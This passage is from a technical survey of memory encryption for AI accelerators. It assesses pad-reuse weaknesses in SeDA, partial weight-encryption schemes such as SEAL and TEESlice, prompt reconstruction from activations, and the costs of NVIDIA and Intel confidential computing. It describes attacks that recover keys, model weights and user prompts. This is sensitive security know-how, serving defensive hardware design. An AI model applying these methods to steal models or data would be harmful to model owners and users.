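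In SeDA, the leak can extend to the key. A 128-bit AES round key consists of four words, and each word after the first is the XOR of the word before it and the matching word of the previous round key. The XOR of two consecutive round keys therefore contains the first three words of the later key. An attacker can recover the fourth by undoing a table lookup, then run the key expansion backwards to get the original key. If neighbouring blocks use consecutive round keys, as they appear to in SeDA's published algorithm, 32 known bytes are enough to decrypt everything under that key.

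For chips that need more pads than there are round keys, SeDA proposes XORing the address and version number into the key before expanding it. The same calculation would recover this modified key, and the attacker could then remove the address and version number because they are not secret. The combinations in the 2026 version block the direct shortcut, but a chip that needs 13 pads per AES result would give an attacker 12 such differences. These would usually be enough to isolate a round key with simple algebra if the attacker knows which combinations the chip uses.

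In counter mode, anyone who knows a block's data also knows its pad, so one pad must reveal nothing about the next. Xuan and colleagues argue that XORing a random-looking value with an unknown fixed one gives another random-looking value. That is true of each pad alone, but an attacker sees several pads made from the same S.

The savings don't justify this risk on the chips the group simulated. At the phone accelerator's 2.75 GHz, one pipelined engine handles 44 GB per second, more than the chip's four memory channels deliver even at the full 10 GB per second listed for each. On a large GPU, the trick would save about 0.1% of the transistors. The power savings would be more attractive, but the GPU would also need many more pads per AES result, which would give an attacker more to analyze.

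### Lightweight ciphers

A simpler cipher can save area and energy without reusing an AES result, but it usually leaves a smaller security margin. Yitbarek and colleagues considered ChaCha8, a version of the widely used ChaCha20 cipher with 8 rounds instead of 20, as a replacement for memory scrambling. It produces a 64-byte pad, enough for a whole line, in a single operation. The best published attacks reach about seven rounds, which leaves a margin of one round, and they need far more computation than any real computer could perform. Comparable attacks on AES with a 128-bit key reach seven of its ten rounds.

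PRINCE, a cipher designed for very short delays, encrypts 8 bytes at a time. Its designers claim that an attacker who knows the contents of 2^n encrypted blocks still needs about 2^(126−n) steps to break it. With 2^40 known blocks, or 8.8 TB of data, the attack would take about 2^86 steps. That is still impractical, but the security margin is much smaller than that of AES, and Rubin's memory can transfer 8.8 TB in half a second. QARMA, which Arm designed into its processors' pointer protection, takes a memory address directly as a tweak, so no separate operation is needed to make one. It has versions with 8-byte and 16-byte blocks.

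The smaller blocks also make deterministic encryption leak more. In the earlier example, where half of the 32-bit activations were zero, one write in 16 produced a recognisable block of zeros. With 8-byte blocks, one write in four would.

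## Is it enough to encrypt only some of the weights?

A chip with too few cipher engines can also send less data through them. Several designs encrypt only the weights that most affect the network's answers and leave the rest readable in DRAM, on the theory that a thief who copies the readable part gets a network that doesn't work. DNNCloak, which encrypts only the record of how it reordered the weights, relies on the same reasoning. Encrypting 1% of the weights in the 70 GB model from the earlier examples would cut the data sent through the engines for each token from 70 GB to 0.7 GB.

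Encrypting only some of the weights can greatly reduce overhead, but the evidence that it is secure is weak so far. Much of that evidence measures how badly the unencrypted weights work exactly as stolen, but a thief can repair them.

### Shifting 20 weights per layer

Sparse fast gradient encryption hides the fewest weights. Cai, Chen and colleagues presented it in 2019 in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*. They designed it for non-volatile memory, which keeps its data without power but wears out a little with every write, so they wanted to change as few weights as possible.

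The method first computes each weight's gradient. Training uses gradients to reduce the network's error, and this method uses them to increase it. In each layer, it picks the weights with the largest gradients and moves them by a fixed amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

`stored weight = weight + ε × sign of gradient`

The key lists the chosen positions and signs, and the processor undoes the change by subtracting the same amount. The scheme uses no cipher, so "encryption" is a loose term here.

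Cai and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 77.38% to 0.144% by shifting up to 20 weights per layer by 0.1. Random guessing scores 0.1%. They changed at most about 2,000 of the network's 44 million weights, and the key would fit in 8 kilobytes. The accuracy of three other networks fell below 1% after shifts of 0.1 or 0.2 to 20 or 30 weights per layer.

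Cai and colleagues then asked whether a thief could find the altered weights. When they recomputed the gradients on the altered ResNet-101, only 14.3% of the altered weights had gradients among the 1,000 largest in their layer, though the figure for VGG-16 was 40.8%. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 weights out of 1,000, so they considered an exhaustive search hopeless. They also found that small shifts kept the altered weights within the layer's normal range.

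That range is an easy test to pass because a few unusually large weights set it. In one plotted ResNet-18 layer, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.034 and the shift was 0.2, about six times as large. Most altered weights in that layer probably ended up among its largest, which would help a thief narrow down the candidates. *MirageNet* (2026) reports a related weakness in designs that alter only some weights. Sorted weights normally form a smooth curve, and the altered ones stand out as anomalies.

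A thief may not need to find the altered weights, because fine-tuning (continuing to train a network on a modest amount of data) adjusts whichever weights cause the errors. More than 99.99% of the weights in the altered ResNet-101 are still correct, so it is a good starting point. Cai and colleagues report no fine-tuning test, but one of their results suggests how much of the original network survives the alteration. Images designed to fool the altered ResNet-101 cut the original's accuracy from 77% to 60%, while images designed with the true weights cut it to 24%.

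### SEAL

Zuo and colleagues designed SEAL, which encrypts about half of the weights. They simulated an older graphics card, NVIDIA's GTX 480, whose memory delivers 177 GB per second. Each of its six memory controllers had one cipher engine, and the engines together handled 48 GB per second. Encrypting everything reduced the number of instructions the card completed per cycle by 30% to 38% on three image classifiers.

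In a convolutional layer, each input channel has its own group of weights. SEAL adds up the absolute values in each group, ranks the groups and encrypts the half with the largest sums. The ranking comes from research on pruning, in which designers could delete the groups with the smallest sums and regain the original accuracy by retraining. The effectiveness of retraining is also a risk, because an attacker who reads the unencrypted weights might use it to make up for the missing ones.

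Encrypting weights is not enough if the activations stay readable. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a thief who sees both the input and the output can solve for the weights. SEAL therefore also encrypts the input channel that belongs to each encrypted group. For a readable output channel, the thief then faces this equation:

`output = hidden input × hidden weights + readable input × readable weights`

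The thief can subtract the last term but still has a product of two unknowns, so Zuo and colleagues conclude that the hidden weights are safe. However, every new input gives the thief another product with the same hidden weights, and the argument does not cover what many such products reveal together. Because a thief often knows the network's inputs and outputs, Zuo and colleagues fully encrypt the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the network's final layer.

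The 2020 version of SEAL uses counter mode and stores each version number beside its data. An extra memory chip, like the one that holds error-correction codes, keeps 8 bytes for each 128-byte line. The version number takes 56 bits, and another bit marks whether the line is encrypted. The controller reads the line and its 8 extra bytes in one access, so it needs no cache for version numbers. An attacker who can alter traffic could roll a version number back, but SEAL's threat model excludes such attacks. The version published in 2021, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, omits this storage layout.

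In the 2020 simulations, SEAL reached 93% to 95% of the unprotected card's speed. Processing an image took 5% to 7% longer than without encryption, compared with 39% to 60% longer with full encryption. In the 2021 version, SEAL ran 1.34 to 1.4 times as fast as full encryption.

These gains depend on a shortage of encryption engines. Zuo and colleagues ruled out adding more because one engine usually took up over a square millimetre in the designs they surveyed, but much smaller ones exist. Covering all 177 GB per second with the 28 nm engines from the GuardNN estimate would take about 4.4 square millimetres and 5.5 watts. On a chip with enough engines, SEAL would mainly save energy. By the earlier estimates, halving the encrypted traffic on a GPU like Rubin would save 20 to 100 watts.

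### SEAL's test with a thief

Unlike Cai and colleagues, Zuo and colleagues tested a thief who retrains the stolen network. They trained victim networks on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 and gave the thief the other 5,000. The thief generated 40,000 more images from these and used the victim network to label them. The thief then copied the readable weights, set the rest to random numbers and trained only those.

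| What the thief can read | Accuracy of the thief's copy |
|---|---|
| All weights | 94% |
| All but the largest 20% | 80% |
| All but the largest 40% or more | About 75% |
| No weights, only the victim's answers | 75% |

When at least half of the weights were encrypted, the copies were also no better for designing images that the victim model would misclassify than copies made only from its outputs. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose to encrypt 50% of the weights.

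The attacker in this test made poor use of the stolen weights. Some copies that included readable weights were worse at fooling the victim model than copies made without any, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that freezing the unimportant weights hindered training. A better attack would train those weights too, or discard them if they didn't help. The attacker also initialized the missing weights randomly, but could have used the weights of a publicly available image classifier instead.

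### Filling the gaps from a public model

Companies often build a private network by fine-tuning a public one, which leaves many weights close to their public values. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tests how this affects designs that keep part of a network in a TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. An attacker can read the part on the GPU as easily as unencrypted weights in DRAM.

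In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the thief downloads a public network of the same type, overwrites its weights with the readable ones from the victim and fine-tunes the result. For the fine-tuning, the thief can use the victim to label pictures, but fewer than 1% as many as its owner trained it on. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three networks, each on four sets of images. The table gives the thief's accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the average over all twelve cases as a multiple of what a thief achieves without any of the victim's weights.

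| What the design hides | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Everything | 15.4% | 1.00 |

Hiding the largest 1% of weights barely hindered the thief. Zhang and colleagues then increased the hidden share until the readable weights no longer helped the thief. When they hid the largest weights first, the TEE had to do 91% of the network's computation on average to reach that point. The figure ranged from 61% to 100% and was 100% in half of the cases. They found no pattern that would let an owner predict it for a new network.

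They did not test SEAL, which also hides activations and protects the first and last layers completely. The multiples also depend on the thief having few labelled pictures, because a thief with more of them does better without any weights. Even so, a thief with a public model got far more out of the readable weights than the thief in SEAL's tests did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to training the network before dividing it, which spreads private information through all the weights. In their design, TEESlice, the owner instead freezes a public network, trains small private additions to it and hides only those. The TEE did about 5% of the computation, and the thief's accuracy was close to that of a thief without any weights. The network lost an average of 0.34% of its accuracy relative to ordinary training, excluding AlexNet, which improved. This approach would also suit memory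 encryption, but it only works if the owner starts from a public network, so a developer who trains a language model from scratch cannot use it.

### Language models

Hiding a few weights may protect a language model even less. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a thief usually wants the model's general abilities for their own task and probably has plenty of examples of that task. Earlier tests, by contrast, typically gave the thief about 1% of the training data.

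The clearest results come from *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights. The attacker replaces the hidden layers with random ones and trains the copy on 51,000 questions and answers. When only the last layer of Llama2-70B was hidden, the copy reached 98% to 99% of the original's score on tests of everyday reasoning. It did worse on factual knowledge, reaching 72% of the original's score on the TriviaQA quiz and 40% on another set of factual questions.

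Hiding the first two layers protected the 70B model about as well as hiding all of them, but hiding the last two protected it much less. On TriviaQA, the copies scored almost zero when a few early layers were hidden. Huang and colleagues also prove that in a simplified, infinitely deep model, replacing an early layer with an imperfect copy makes the output collapse.

This is the best evidence for partial protection of a language model, but the thief in these tests replaces the protected weights with random numbers. That is realistic if no related model is public. If the owner had fine-tuned a public model, the thief could use that model's early layers instead, as Zhang and colleagues did with image classifiers.

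Other designs still rely on the weaker measure. *LoREnc* (2026) hides a small mathematical component of the weights and reports that GPT-2 and Llama 3 produce poor text without that component. It also tests a thief who fine-tunes the model with up to 100,000 samples, but on an image generator rather than a language model.

Some related designs leave all the weights readable but scramble them, for example by shuffling rows and columns, and keep the secret order in a TEE. Attackers have broken several of these. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the ArrowMatch attack undoes shuffling and rescaling by matching the scrambled columns to those of a public model. The ArrowCloak defense added a secret vector to the weights to prevent this, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it.

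The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) works without a public model. In the targeted designs, the TEE hides activations by adding noise, which it mixes from a small, fixed set of secret vectors to save time. All the noise therefore lies in a low-dimensional space that an observer can work out from enough traffic. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and at that rate all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The weakness resembles a reused pad in counter mode, which also avoids computing fresh randomness each time.

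### Evidence that would justify partial encryption

A convincing test would give the thief everything a probe on the memory bus can see, the closest public model and as much data as a competitor could realistically collect, and would let the thief retrain every weight. It should measure how much data and computation the readable weights save the thief, compared with having only the model's answers. For a language model, the test should include fine-tuning for a new task as well as general benchmarks. The owner would have to repeat it for each model, because the safe share varied so much in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

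An argument based on how the owner made the weights is stronger than any such test, because a test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Weights that the owner copied unchanged from a public model reveal nothing private. If the owner leaves any other weights unencrypted, security depends on nobody finding a better way to reconstruct the encrypted ones. Full encryption with computed version numbers slows an accelerator by a few percent, so taking that risk gains little unless the chip has far too few encryption engines.

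### Why activations need their own argument

Ranking weights by importance doesn't show which activations are safe to expose. Readable activations can reveal encrypted weights, and this is easy with a language model. If a layer takes 4,096 numbers per token as input, each of its outputs depends on 4,096 weights. Every token gives one equation in those weights, so a single prompt of somewhat more than 4,096 tokens could be enough to solve for all of them, apart from rounding errors.

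Activations can also reveal the user's text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from activations in the middle of a Llama-3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. The attack can work without the victim's exact weights if the thief has the public model that the victim's model derives from. Four defences did not fully prevent the attack. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) used a model's weights and last-layer activations to recover 73 of 100 ten-token prompts exactly. It recommends treating these activations as carefully as the text.

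Zuo and colleagues assumed that the thief knows the input, as the owner of a self-driving car can see what its cameras see. Under that assumption, SEAL can leave half of the activation channels unencrypted in most layers, as long as they don't expose the weights. On a rented server, the input belongs to someone other than the thief. An operator who left part of the activations or the KV cache unencrypted there would have to show that nobody can reconstruct the conversation from that part, which tests of a stolen model's accuracy don't measure.

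## Which chips that run AI encrypt their memory, and what does it cost them?

The GPUs that run most large language models store all weights and KV caches unencrypted in HBM, even in NVIDIA's secure mode. Current server processors and some small chips for robots and vehicles can encrypt their DRAM. Product descriptions often use "encrypted" for the links between chips as well as for memory, and most published speed figures for protected GPUs measure the slowdown from protecting the links.

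### How NVIDIA protects HBM without encrypting it

NVIDIA introduced its secure mode, called confidential computing, on the H100 GPU in 2023. The company's engineers wrote that the H100's on-package HBM "is not encrypted" because they consider it secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers. The GPU therefore reads weights at full speed and calculates with them without decrypting them first.

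The H100 controls access to the data in its HBM instead of encrypting it. In confidential mode, it sets aside a protected region of that memory. Firewalls stop the CPU from reading the region over PCIe and other GPUs from reading it over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. Customers' programs can move data out of the region only through copy engines that encrypt it first. These rules stop a malicious hypervisor or another customer from reading the data, but they don't stop someone from probing the wires between the GPU and its memory stacks.

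NVIDIA does not promise protection against an attacker who opens the GPU package to probe its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) include stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data among the company's goals, but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of the H100's confidential mode, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) place HBM probing in this category and consider it technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

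For DDR memory, NVIDIA's goal depends on other companies' processors. Its confidential mode requires a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and on Intel and AMD servers, those companies' engines encrypt the CPU's memory. TEE.fail and DDRop got past that encryption with DDR5 interposers, and TEE.fail also made unprotected workloads pass NVIDIA's attestation. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against such attacks, so NVIDIA's stated goal exceeds the protection its partners' hardware provides.

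Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its HBM. Jain and colleagues write that it does not. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that Blackwell's B100 introduced HBM encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data as encrypted "in GPU memory", but they attribute none of the slowdown they measured to this encryption.

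NVIDIA's own documents support Jain and colleagues. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential computing software cover Hopper GPUs, the Blackwell B200 and a Blackwell card with memory outside the package, but mention encrypted memory traffic only for that last card. Nertney and Mandakolathur present encrypted NVLink as Blackwell's addition and don't list encrypted HBM, though one sentence refers loosely to keys for "GPU memories". The B200 almost certainly stores plaintext in its HBM.

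### What confidential mode encrypts

Confidential mode encrypts the data that enters and leaves the GPU with AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a MAC. Loading a model takes three steps:

1. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, agrees on secret keys with the GPU.
2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of the CPU's memory that the GPU is allowed to read.
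3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the MAC, decrypts the weights and writes them to HBM as plaintext.

Each message on the link uses a new number in place of a version number. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the receiver keeps its own count of messages and ignores the number sent with each one, so the check fails if an attacker records a message and resends it. The link therefore has confidentiality, integrity and freshness even against an attacker with a probe. The DRAM in current Intel and AMD servers does not have all three against such an attacker.

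Eight H100s can share a protected virtual machine, but data then crosses NVLink unencrypted. This exposes activations, which GPUs exchange for every layer when they split a model between them. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a replacement for bounce buffers in which the CPU and GPU encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware and the GPU accesses the virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU and GPU must both support it.

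### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload in an ordinary virtual machine and again in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. The difference therefore includes the slowdown from TDX on the CPU as well as from protecting the GPUs' links. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they also publish the configurations that performed badly.

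| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, modified serving software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |

Slowdown here means fewer tokens per second for inference and more time per step for training. The multi-GPU inference tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture of experts with 229 billion weights. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead in its own tests of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

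**None of these figures includes a slowdown from encrypting HBM.** The B200's arithmetic units read plaintext from HBM in both runs, and Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the calculations themselves. If NVIDIA added cipher engines for HBM, any slowdown from them would add to these figures.

Much of the 34–39% loss comes from how the CPU and GPU coordinate. After each step, the GPU copies the new tokens to the CPU. Serving software normally lets the GPU start the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait. With 64 simultaneous requests to a small model, Qwen3-8B, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread and made two smaller changes. A larger model on one GPU then ran within 1% of its normal speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other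 combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%.

Launching a calculation on the GPU also takes longer, because the CPU sends each launch command through an encrypted channel. This raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In each step, the serving program vLLM generated one token for each of eight conversations, which took about 185 launches. The extra launch time added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, so output dropped by a third. The delay matters less with larger batches, because each step then does more work.

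The remedy is to record a whole step as a single graph that the CPU can launch with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates a language model's 181 launches per step. In confidential mode, a step took 2.4 times as long as normal without the graph and 1.04 times as long with it.

### Encrypted NVLink and training

Better software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data, and increased the delay for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For the operation that adds up partial results from all GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, but the speeds they list are 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it, a loss of 16%.

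This slows a model more when its GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. They exchange a lot of data to process the prompt, but little to generate each further token. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the slowdown fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. These figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points, and repeated runs with the longer answers gave a slowdown of about 3%. Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight halved that slowdown and still produced 94% as many tokens per second.

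Confidential mode slows every training step because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data in each one, whereas long answers dilute the slowdown when a model generates text. A 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds per step in confidential mode, compared with 13.95 seconds without it. With 8-bit numbers, the same model took 24% longer, a result left out of the headline range of 10–13%. The arithmetic became faster, so communication took up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

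### Energy and loading time

Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use, which is true when the software is well configured. On one GPU with 64 simultaneous requests, their power and speed figures work out to 0.276 joules per token without confidential mode and 0.275 with it. In the badly configured test with Qwen3-8B, the GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting, but it produced so many fewer tokens that each one took 29% more energy. These figures cover only the GPU, not any extra work by the CPU.

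Loading a model takes much longer in confidential mode because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. In different tests, Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at 3.5 and about 10 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second for ordinary transfers. The 70 GB model from the earlier examples would take 7 to 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. This is a minor delay for a service that runs for weeks. The slower transfers matter more if the server keeps moving KV caches between the GPU and the CPU, which Asad and Grunseid advise against in confidential mode.

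Spreading a model over several servers is harder still, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measured limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode.

### Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's current rack-scale system, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs and treats the whole rack as one TEE. In its technical description of the platform, NVIDIA lists what the rack encrypts:

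- NVLink, which connects the GPUs
- NVLink-C2C, which connects CPUs to GPUs and to each other
- PCIe traffic to devices

NVIDIA's list also includes a protocol for admitting devices to the TEE, but not HBM4 or the CPUs' memory. VentureBeat wrote that the system "encrypts every bus", which goes further than the list, since a GPU's connection to its HBM4 is also a bus. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, it is safer for a model's owner to assume that Rubin holds plaintext in HBM4, as the earlier generations do.

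The Vera CPU, by contrast, probably encrypts the DRAM of protected virtual machines. Its predecessor, Grace, had no confidential computing, but according to Tom's Hardware, Vera includes Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, which provides for this encryption. NVIDIA's datasheet for Vera lists confidential computing as "Yes" but does not mention memory encryption.

Vera's memory needs encryption more than the GPU's because its LPDDR5X chips sit on removable modules. NVIDIA promotes this memory as a place for KV caches that don't fit in HBM, and programs can use both memories as a single pool.

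### Graphics memory outside the package

One NVIDIA GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts its main memory. It has 96 GB of GDDR7, according to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*. The GDDR7 chips sit on the card, outside the GPU's package. In confidential mode, the card encrypts all traffic between the GPU and these chips.

This is consistent with the reason NVIDIA's engineers gave for leaving HBM unencrypted, that it is hard to reach. The release notes don't specify the cipher or whether the card also detects altered or replayed data. They cover only confidential mode on this product, so they are no evidence that ordinary graphics cards encrypt their memory.

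| NVIDIA GPU | Main memory | Memory encrypted in confidential mode | Links encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM, in the package | No | PCIe |
| B200 | HBM, in the package | Almost certainly not | PCIe, NVLink |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7, on the card | Yes | PCIe |
| Rubin | HBM4, in the package | Not on NVIDIA's list | PCIe, NVLink, NVLink-C2C |

### AMD's Helios and MI455X

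AMD uses the term "memory encryption" for Helios, its competing rack, and for the MI455X GPUs inside it, but the term alone does not establish that the GPUs' HBM4 is encrypted. The rack's EPYC processors use ordinary DRAM, which they have been able to encrypt since their first generation, so a rack could offer memory encryption while its HBM4 held plaintext.

It is safer to assume that the term covers the processors' DRAM. An owner who needs encrypted HBM would need to ask AMD whether the GPU's own memory controllers encrypt HBM4, with which cipher, and who can turn the encryption off. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA, which builds confidential computing into every component, with AMD, which prioritizes open standards for connecting chips, but this difference in emphasis doesn't establish whether HBM4 is encrypted.

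### Jetson and Neural-ART

The memory subsystem in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Thor modules, which are small computers for robots and vehicles, encrypts data with AES-XTS by default. The CPU and the accelerators share DRAM chips, so the same encryption engines can protect weights, activations and camera images.

NVIDIA calls the added latency low, which is plausible because neural networks mostly read memory in long, predictable runs. The encryption has the usual limits of AES-XTS against an attacker with access to the memory bus. Software with permission to read the memory gets plaintext, so Naskar's method of copying weights with administrator rights could still work.

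ST, a microcontroller maker, keeps the weights for its Neural-ART accelerator encrypted in memory, and the accelerator decrypts them as it transfers them in. A CPU program that reads the same addresses gets ciphertext. Naskar proposed the same arrangement for Tessera.

Encrypting the weights does not protect activations that the chip writes to external memory, although a small network may keep all of its activations on the chip. An attacker who controls the software might also be able to make the accelerator write the decrypted weights back to external memory, unless the hardware prevents it.

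### Language models on encrypted server memory

A CPU that runs a language model inside a TEE reads all its weights from encrypted DRAM, so it gives a more direct measure of the cost than a GPU with plaintext HBM. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon servers. They compared an unprotected server without virtual machines, an ordinary virtual machine, a TDX virtual machine and an SGX enclave. These are the slowdowns on a single processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128:

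| Comparison | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine against no virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| TDX against ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| TDX against no virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| SGX against no virtual machine | 4.8–6.2% |

The first row is the overhead of virtualization, which most cloud customers already have. The second row is the additional overhead of TDX, which includes memory encryption and other changes. For example, TDX ignores requests for 1 GB memory pages and uses 2 MB pages, so the processor looks up addresses more often. In a separate test on two processors, smaller pages alone slowed an ordinary virtual machine by 3.2% to 5.2%. SGX avoids virtualization, but programs have to leave the enclave for some operations, which also takes time.

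Memory encryption alone therefore probably adds less than 7% overhead in these tests, but they don't show how much less. They might not isolate its effect at all, because Intel's firmware can encrypt ordinary virtual machines with the machine-wide key. If it did so here, both sides of the second comparison would include the decryption delay. A cleaner test would run the same language model with Total Memory Encryption on and then off, as Wang and colleagues did with their programs.

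Chrapek and colleagues found signs that memory traffic affects how much TDX slows a model. Within each layer, the steps that moved the most data accounted for most of the time that TDX added. The slowdown also shrank when the processor did more arithmetic per byte. With 64 requests at once and 16-bit numbers, TDX reduced throughput by only about 2%. Longer prompts also reduced the slowdown at first, but past about 2,048 tokens it grew again, because the KV cache no longer fitted in the processor's caches and had to come from DRAM. These results are what one would expect if encryption slowed memory accesses but not arithmetic.

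Larger models slowed down more, for other reasons. The 70-billion-weight model didn't fit in the memory of one processor, and on two processors TDX slowed it by 12% to 24%. The processors encrypt the link between them, and TDX did not keep data in the memory nearest to the cores that needed it. SGX placed data so poorly that the slowdown reached 230%. Intel and the operating system's developers could fix much of this in software, without changing the cipher.

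The evidence for AMD's processors is less direct. Chrapek and colleagues chose Intel because its chips have special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and they cite earlier benchmarks in which AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX had similar overheads. In their one test on AMD servers, an H100 GPU generating text with Llama 2 7B lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode. But the weights were in the GPU's unencrypted HBM, so this result is only weak evidence about the overhead of encrypted DRAM.

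At cloud prices, running this small model with short prompts and one request at a time cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a CPU server protected by TDX. At 128 simultaneous requests, the costs were about equal. A CPU would be far too slow for most large services, but a company that runs a small model on sensitive records could pay less for encrypted memory by using one.

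### Would encrypting HBM cost too much?

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead on every memory access", because a GPU reads the model's weights on every pass. Chrapek and colleagues expect a noticeable overhead, because they found that memory encryption added significant overhead on CPUs.

The comparison with CPUs probably exaggerates the problem, because a GPU runs thousands of threads and can switch to others while some wait for memory. NVIDIA's engineers also did not give overhead as their reason for leaving HBM unencrypted.

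The simulations of MGX and SeDA suggest a slowdown of a few percent or less, but this may not hold for a large GPU, since the simulated chips had memory hundreds of times slower than Rubin's. By the earlier estimates, enough cipher engines for Rubin would use very few of its transistors, so power is the bigger concern.

Existing products are better evidence than the simulations that fast memory encryption is feasible. Encrypting the RTX PRO 6000's GDDR7 at its full bandwidth of about 1.6 TB per second would take around 100 pipelined engines at 1 GHz. Rubin also has to encrypt up to 3.6 TB per second of NVLink traffic, almost a fifth of its HBM bandwidth. NVIDIA has therefore already built encryption that runs far faster than in the simulations, although Rubin's HBM4 would need about five times as much encryption capacity as its NVLink.

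Few operators of large GPUs would accept the extra memory traffic of an integrity tree like the first SGX's, so "prohibitive" is a fair description of it. AES-XTS adds no traffic and MACs over large blocks add little, so the word does not fit them. NVIDIA could encrypt HBM without a tree, but unless the GPU also used MACs and computed its own version numbers, the encrypted memory would have some of the weaknesses that bus attacks exploit on servers.

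Researchers could measure how much memory encryption slows real hardware by running the same language model on an RTX PRO 6000 with confidential mode on and off. They could use a workload limited almost entirely by memory speed, such as generating a long answer for a single user. If they recorded each step as a single graph and moved the copying of tokens to a separate thread, as Asad and Grunseid did, most of the remaining slowdown would probably come from encrypting the GDDR7.
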